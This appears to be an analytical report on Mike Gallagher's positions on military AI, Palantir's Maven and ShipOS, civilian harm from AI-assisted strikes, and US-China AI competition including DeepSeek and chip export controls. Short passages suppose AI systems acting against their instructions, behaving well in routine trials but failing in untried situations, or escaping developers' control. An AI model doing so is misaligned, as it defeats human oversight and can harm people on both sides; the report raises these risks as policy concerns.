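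According to the interview summary, the 160 hours were the weekly work of four full-time planners. On a rough estimate, their wages and overheads might come to $1 million a year, while the contract is worth up to $224 million a year. Saving planners' time at a few yards will not repay that, so ShipOS has to make submarines arrive sooner or cost less to justify the contract.

ShipOS might help yards build submarines faster. A yard that can rebuild its schedule in 10 minutes instead of a week can replan whenever a part is late, rather than working from an outdated plan most of the time. This seems a much stronger argument for ShipOS than the labor savings. But a submarine takes millions of hours of work, mostly by welders, pipefitters and electricians, and a better schedule helps only to the extent that they were idle or doing jobs in the wrong order. It can't make up for a shortage of welders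 or a dry dock that needs rebuilding. Williams (2026) reported in *The Navy's public shipyards will take more decades to repair, GAO says* that the repairs will outlast any deadline Gallagher has mentioned.

The main measure of ShipOS's success is the number of submarines delivered. The yards have recently been building a little over one Virginia-class attack submarine a year, and the Navy wants two. A news search found no ShipOS results from 2026. The initial contract runs until about the end of 2027, and the first real test of the software's value will be whether the companies then pay for it themselves.

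### Weapons and human control

Gallagher has been less specific about combat. On the Arm podcast, he said that Palantir's software lets troops make sense of the battlefield, "see bad guys" and "target more precisely". In the December 2025 interview, he presented the Maven Smart System, the Palantir product at the center of the Pentagon's Maven program, as the way for US and allied forces to share one picture of a war in the Pacific. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists detecting objects in images, managing targets and planning operations among its functions.

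He has long wanted more uncrewed craft. At the Hudson event, he asked the Navy to speed up work on medium and large autonomous surface vessels, underwater vehicles and some aircraft. A year later, he argued that the future fleet would depend more on autonomous vessels, which would also ease the Navy's difficulty finding sailors. That is a sensible reason to want them, though the Navy has struggled to build them. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* that GAO found the Navy must improve how it develops such systems.

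A search found no public statement by Gallagher on how much control a person should keep over an autonomous weapon. His colleague Shyam Sankar told CBS in October 2026 that AI does not pick targets and that targeting is a process (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Rozouvan spoke with Palantir staff in May and reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the system can be automated until a person approves the target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved and passed on targeting information through a phone or tablet link. The two accounts are compatible, because a person can approve a target without having found it.

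Gallagher comes closest to addressing the risk that AI gets things wrong in his answer to a question on the Arm podcast about regulating language models. He wanted to give AI to the people who would use it, correct it as they reported problems, and work out the right guardrails along the way. He called it "the height of hubris" to think that a few officials could write a perfect framework in advance, even with help from the leading experts. He also praised the Biden administration's executive order on AI for treating each sector separately, and called concerns about safe use legitimate.

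As with testing, learning from errors in use suits planning software better than weapons, because a weapon's first serious error may kill someone. Gallagher didn't discuss AI that acts against its instructions. Field trials are a weak safeguard against that too, because a system may behave well through months of routine use and go wrong only in a situation nobody tried.

### Claude at the Pentagon

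Palantir doesn't make the language models in its products, which became a political problem in 2026. In November 2024, it had joined Amazon and Anthropic in offering Anthropic's AI model Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. Claude became part of the Maven Smart System. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified settings until early 2026.

Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out over who sets the limits. Anthropic would not let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it would use AI lawfully and would accept no further restrictions from a supplier. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reported that Anthropic had refused to sign a contract for "all lawful uses", and that officials were hinting they might bar subcontractors such as Palantir from using Anthropic's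 models.

The Pentagon and Anthropic failed to reach a compromise at the end of February. President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which stops contractors from using its products in military work. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, calls the move unprecedented against an American company. Anthropic sued, and meanwhile the military kept using Claude in its war with Iran.

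In March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic and would probably work with other models in future (Bloomberg, *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat*, 2026). By October, Sankar was saying that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations. He named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run. Sankar was assessing his own company's product, and his claim helps Palantir sell the ability to switch models.

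A search found no comment by Gallagher on the dispute. His 2024 remarks don't settle which side he would take, because he objected to officials writing rules in advance, whereas Anthropic was a private company setting terms for its own product.

### Civilian harm

Since the war with Iran, arguments about AI targeting have focused on particular deaths. Sankar called the war the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Brian Hudson writes in Foreign Policy in Focus that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes. On February 28, one strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Iranian authorities said it killed between 155 and more than 175 people, most of them students and teachers. An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible. While the investigation was still under way, the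 Pentagon gave Maven long-term status to secure its funding and spread its use.

Maven's part in nearly every strike doesn't show that AI caused this one. Hudson mainly objects that the Pentagon has a system for getting faster from information to attack, but no equally clear public requirement to slow down after grave harm to civilians. He also doubts that a "human in the loop" is much protection, because someone who sees only a final recommendation, can't inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgment.

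Sankar's own figures make that worry more concrete. He says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, planning time has fallen from about four hours of labor per strike to about 14 seconds. A planner working at that speed could hardly notice that a building on the list was a school, though other staff may still check the targets separately.

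Palantir's pitch about protecting civilians, which TIME described in November, is plausible in principle. Its software could keep lists of schools and hospitals up to date, warn when a satellite image is old, and record who approved a strike and on what evidence. Gallagher's phrase about targeting more precisely is an early and much vaguer version of this claim. But precision protects civilians only if the operators have identified the target correctly.

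Gallagher's case needs evidence from people outside Palantir, and the Pentagon now has fewer people who could provide it. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. The plan grew out of a protection center that Congress had ordered during Trump's first term, according to *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon has since sharply cut its work on assessing risks to civilians. To show that AI has made strikes safer, investigators would have to compare civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without it, and publish the results even when they embarrass the Pentagon or Palantir.

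## China's AI progress, DeepSeek and the American lead

Gallagher thinks that the United States is in a new cold war with China, that AI is one of the main fronts, and that the United States should aim to win. But he has said little about Chinese AI itself. The most detailed evidence of his views comes from letters about computer chips that he signed as chairman of the Select Committee.

### Victory as the aim

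In *No Substitute for Victory*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on April 10, 2024, Gallagher and Matt Pottinger objected to President Biden's policy of "managing competition" with Beijing. They compared it to détente, the American attempt in the 1970s to ease tensions with the Soviet Union, and they think détente gave Moscow time to arm. By their definition, the United States wins when China's leaders stop trying to prevail over it in a hot or cold war, and when Chinese people find inspiration to explore forms of government that don't rely on repression.

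The essay sets out a program to rearm the US military, reduce China's economic leverage and recruit allies. AI comes mainly under the goal of reducing China's leverage. Gallagher and Pottinger want to cut off China's access to Western technology, and they treat the existing controls on advanced chips as a model for controls on quantum computing and biotechnology. In Hudson Institute's *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), the transcript of a May 16 event, Gallagher said the medium-term task was to keep China from controlling "the commanding heights of critical technology". He wants to separate the two economies selectively. Wisconsin farmers could still sell soybeans to China, and Americans could buy cheap Chinese textiles as long as they weren't made with forced labor.

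In *What Does America Want From China?*, Doshi, Weiss and colleagues answered that Gallagher and Pottinger's strategy was a bet on unlimited confrontation until the Communist Party collapsed, and that it risked "runaway escalation". Gallagher and Pottinger say they have been misread, and in a letter published in The Washington Post on May 8, 2024, *The high cost of failing to contain China*, they pointed out that they had explicitly disavowed regime change. They had, but their second condition for victory is a hope that China will be governed differently, and Beijing is unlikely to see much difference between that and regime change.

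The letter also answered the columnist Fareed Zakaria, who thought China's economy was too large to contain. Gallagher and Pottinger noted that the CIA put the Soviet economy of the mid-1970s at 57% of America's, not far below China's 65% today. The two figures aren't comparable, because the CIA adjusted for differences in prices, while the 65% uses market exchange rates. With a similar adjustment, China's economy is already larger than America's.

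*Why Trying to 'Defeat' the Chinese Communist Party Could Backfire*, published in The National Interest, favors a more limited goal than defeating the Party: a balance of power that favors the United States. The choice of goal matters less for AI policy than the debate suggests, because someone who only wants to stay ahead of China would also restrict its access to chips and build data centers. It matters more for whether the two governments can agree on anything.

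### A "narrow" lead

At an Axios event on November 13, 2024, Gallagher warned against complacency in the AI race. A month later, he told Bloomberg that his work at Palantir was to help the United States and its allies prepare for a technological arms race with China while preventing a war.

His description of the American lead as "narrow" is harder to date, because the source, a short Hudson Institute notice about a Fox Business appearance, gives no day or year. According to Fox Business, he warns in another undated clip that the United States risks losing the "AI cold war". The Fox News AI newsletter of April 3, 2026 included a clip of a Palantir official on a "new Cold War" with China (Fox News, 2026). If that clip is from one of these two appearances, that appearance took place by April 3.

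None of the summaries gives a number of months or names a model, so it is unclear what "narrow" means. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, gave a more specific estimate. Discussing DeepSeek in January 2025, he said that the United States was three to six months ahead and that China was catching up very quickly, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group.

### What DeepSeek released

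DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund. It released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024 and R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, on January 20, 2025. Both were open-weight models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that V3 had reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a limited computing budget. R1 came close to o1, then OpenAI's leading public reasoning model, in mathematics and programming.

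DeepSeek's engineers saved computing power in several ways. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, but it uses only about 37 billion of them to produce each piece of text. To train R1, they gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct answers, which reduced the need for human-written worked examples. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, though many people took it for the cost of the whole project.

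DeepSeek's R1 surprised Washington because many officials had assumed that export controls were keeping Chinese companies well behind, and that only enormous spending could produce a leading model. The day after R1's release, Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, described both the administration and investors as caught off guard. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" and threatened tariffs on chips from Taiwan, according to the law firm Mintz's *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025). Lawmakers and technology companies called for tighter export controls.

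### Gallagher's missing reaction

Searches turned up no interview, article or post from January to March 2025 in which Gallagher discussed DeepSeek, so his conclusions about its chips, about copying and about American policy are unknown. He did speak in public during this period. The Washington Times (2025) reported that at the Munich Security Conference in February, he explained how the TikTok bill was revived after the Hamas attack on Israel. He may have discussed DeepSeek in television appearances that have no transcript.

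Statements about DeepSeek by Gallagher's former committee and his employer, Palantir, are easy to mistake for his. In a January 30 letter quoted in Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025), the leaders of the Select Committee urged the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, to consider more controls on the chips DeepSeek relied on. Gallagher had left the committee nine months earlier. Bajwa reported for Reuters that in early February Palantir's chief revenue officer, Ryan Taylor, said the company would "strongly discourage" customers from using DeepSeek and that he didn't think any US government customer would be able to.

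On the same earnings call, Shyam Sankar praised R1's engineering as "exquisite" and said Americans could no longer tell themselves that the Chinese only copy. Constellation Research's *Palantir CTO* (2025) also quotes him saying that the price of running AI models was "dropping like a rock". Lower prices help Palantir, which builds on other companies' models. Gallagher may agree with his colleagues, but there is no record of it.

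### Chips and export controls

Gallagher's record as chairman is directly relevant to DeepSeek. The October 2022 export controls barred companies from selling China powerful AI chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so slow connections waste computing time. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China, including the H800, that kept most of their computing power but had connections below the limit.

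On July 28, 2023, Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the commerce secretary to close gaps in the chip controls. They were concerned that Chinese companies had found legal ways around the rules, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi* (2023). Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Urge Commerce to Tighten China Chip Controls* (2023) reports that they wanted the 600-gigabyte limit lowered enough to defeat "clever engineering" and the rules extended to Chinese companies that use cloud computing services.

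The Commerce Department barred the H800 that October. DeepSeek later trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Gallagher's letter probably came too late to keep all of those chips out of China, but he and Krishnamoorthi had identified the right weakness 18 months before R1. MeriTalk reported that Gallagher's successor as chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote in a letter of January 28, 2026, that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help in getting more out of its H800s.

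Another of Gallagher's proposals was less practical. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design* (November 2, 2023), he and others asked the Commerce Department to use export controls against China's misuse of open-source technology for designing chips. He saw chip design as a chokepoint worth protecting because Western companies dominate it, but it is hard to stop Chinese engineers from using designs that anyone can download.

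In January 2024 Gallagher's committee asked the heads of Intel, Nvidia and Micron to testify about the industry's difficulties, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Select Committee Seeks Testimony From 3 Chipmakers* (2024). A search found no comment by him since he left Congress on Nvidia's sales to China, although US policy on them changed several times in 2025. The Trump administration banned sales of the H20, another Nvidia chip made for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Moolenaar objected, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). In December Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200 if the United States received a 25% cut. Pottinger testified against that decision, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*.

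In December 2024 Gallagher predicted "a more aggressive policy on China" under Trump, which turned out to be wrong about chips. At Hudson in May 2024 he complained that the Biden administration was occasionally tough on export controls but exempted sales to Huawei, which created confusion and weakened the government's sense of urgency. That criticism also applies to Trump's decisions. If Gallagher thinks the same of the H200 sales, he has good reasons to keep quiet, because the administration is Palantir's most important customer and Palantir announced a partnership with Nvidia in October 2025.

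### Energy and nuclear power

Gallagher has been more outspoken about electricity. In an interview on June 26, 2025, he argued that the United States can't lead in AI without a nuclear revival, according to TBPN Digest's *Palantir's Mike Gallagher on the nuclear OS deal, NATO strategy* (2025). He also worried that China could export reactors to developing countries as it did cheap Huawei telecommunications networks, which it sold before the United States had an answer.

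At the time, he was promoting Palantir's five-year, $100 million deal to supply software to The Nuclear Company, which wants to build reactors faster. The software would track thousands of parts, delivery times, costs and tests, much as Palantir's products do for Airbus. The deal is worth $20 million a year, or about 0.2% of Palantir's annualized revenue based on its latest quarter, so it gives him a much smaller financial interest in nuclear power than he has in military AI.

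Gallagher is right that energy is a Chinese strength. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which partly makes up for its weaker chips, because a company with cheap power can run more of them. But nuclear power is a slow way to protect a lead measured in months. According to the summary, a reactor takes more than a decade to build. Even if software halved that time, a plant ordered in 2025 would start up after several more generations of AI models. In the meantime, data centers need gas turbines, batteries and quicker connections to the grid. Hudson Institute's notice of one of his television appearances, *Unleashing American Energy and Advancing AI Are Key to Outpacing China*, mentions American energy in general but not which of these he would put first.

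### Talent and rare earths

At the Axios event, Gallagher called AI innovation ultimately a "human problem". He said the country has to attract the best people, at home and from abroad, and make it easier for them to work in or with government. He added that Alex Karp's public statement that America was a force for good had been a "recruiting bonanza". In a later undated appearance, which the Hudson Institute summarizes in *The Role of Education in US-China AI Competition*, he called for education reform.

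He doesn't seem to have said what he would change in schools or the visa system. Education reform is as slow as building reactors, while visa changes could have an effect within a year. Visa policy would also require him to weigh attracting talent against security, because many leading researchers at American AI companies grew up in China. A government preparing for a long cold war will want to screen such people more strictly, and some of them will go elsewhere.

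Rare earths are metals used in the magnets of electric motors, drones and fighter jets. Introducing Hudson Institute's *Securing America's Critical Mineral Supply Chain* (2026) on March 4, Gallagher said that China mines about 60% of the world's supply and processes over 90%. In the Select Committee's war games, China could halt production of everything from phones to F-35s. He concluded that the United States can't deter a country it depends on economically. He praised the work of his guest, Representative Rob Wittman, whose bill would guarantee minimum prices for minerals so that Chinese producers can't bankrupt new mines by selling below cost.

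American dependence on Chinese rare earths also weakens Gallagher's policy on chips. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths and magnets during its trade dispute with Washington, and the Trump administration made concessions to get them flowing again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked that bargain to the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. If the United States wants to keep chips from China for years, it first needs to make its own magnets, or at least get them from an ally. Securing rare earths therefore looks like the most urgent of Gallagher's remedies after the chip controls.

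### The lead in late 2026

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the best American models by some months. That lag looks about as long as it did when Sacks described it nearly two years ago, so "narrow" is a fair description, though China hasn't caught up as quickly as one might have expected from Sacks's remark. AI has also been improving faster, so the same lag probably means a bigger difference in what the models can do. These comparisons cover only released models.

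Part of China's AI progress comes from distilling American models. Engineers put huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and train their own on its answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

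If the US official is right, chip controls leave much of the problem unsolved. A company needs chips to train on a rival's answers, but it can collect those answers from anywhere with an internet connection. American AI companies would have to detect and block the accounts used to collect them, and Gallagher doesn't appear to have addressed this. A company that learns from its rival's answers will also find it easier to catch up with that rival than to overtake it.

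American companies have been adopting Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, a November 2026 article in The Record, covers a Republican report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The House chairmen call the use of Chinese models a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to bar them from federal contract work.

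Gallagher's comparison with Huawei fits AI better than it fits reactors. A country can have the best AI and still lose customers to a rival whose product is nearly as good and much cheaper. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can run a downloaded model on its own servers without sending data to China. It still risks hidden flaws or political bias in the model, and reliance on a Chinese company for the next version.

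A lead of a few months matters less to the armed forces than how soon they can use a new model. The Pentagon can lose that much time on a single contract. Gallagher's complaints about slow buying are therefore valid even if he is wrong about the size of the lead.

### Do export controls backfire?

Georgia Tech's Internet Governance Project argued after DeepSeek's release that export controls were making Chinese companies more competitive. Engineers who can't buy the best chips learn to do more with what they have, and Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) adds a warning from the Cold War. The Western allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, but the list of controlled goods grew, enforcement weakened and Moscow got key technologies anyway. This history is awkward for Gallagher, who usually treats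 the Cold War as a model.

In testimony to a House committee, Fist pointed out that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips and built on American research. Fist also quoted the company's founder as saying that its problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips." American companies can also copy DeepSeek's published methods and apply them with far more computing power, so greater efficiency alone doesn't close the gap.

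Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* disputes the claim that selling chips to China keeps it dependent. Chinese officials have told AI companies to use Chinese chips for running models, while considering H200s for advanced research. Beijing intends to replace American chips whether or not Washington sells them, so the sales would mostly help China keep up until it can replace them.

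The export controls have probably slowed China, though nobody can say by how much, because we can't observe how China would have progressed without them. In four years they have not given the United States a wide lead. This is partly because of the loophole Gallagher complained about and the policy reversals since 2025, so it is hard to judge how a stricter and steadier policy would have worked.

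### Racing and cooperation

Axios reported Gallagher's warning about complacency and added that AI experts thought it increasingly important for the US and China to find common ground on safety. The two countries were finding this harder because each lacked even a basic understanding of the other's approach. Governments and companies that fear losing a close race may cut back on testing. An AI system that escapes its developers' control, or helps a terrorist make a weapon, could harm both countries, whichever one built it.

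Gallagher is skeptical of AI talks with China. He and Pottinger listed a new dialogue on responsible AI among the meager results of Biden's diplomacy, and said Beijing was already using AI to spread fake images and propaganda to Americans. American and Chinese officials held the first round of that dialogue in Geneva, but it produced no joint statement. Two days later, at Hudson, Gallagher argued that trying to cooperate on AI and climate change while competing elsewhere leaves officials unsure what the policy is.

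But on November 16, 2024, three days after Gallagher's warning at the Axios event, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Although the promise was modest and included no way to check compliance, it suggests that the two governments can agree on a specific danger without becoming friends or slowing their research. Even Ronald Reagan, whom Gallagher and Pottinger hold up as the president who set out to win the Cold War, signed a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles.

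Gallagher could accept agreements of this kind with little change to his position. He and Pottinger don't rule out intensive diplomacy, but they want it only when both governments see the United States as the stronger side. If the American lead in AI is as narrow as he says, though, Chinese leaders may not see the United States as stronger for years, and some of the dangers worth discussing could arrive before then.
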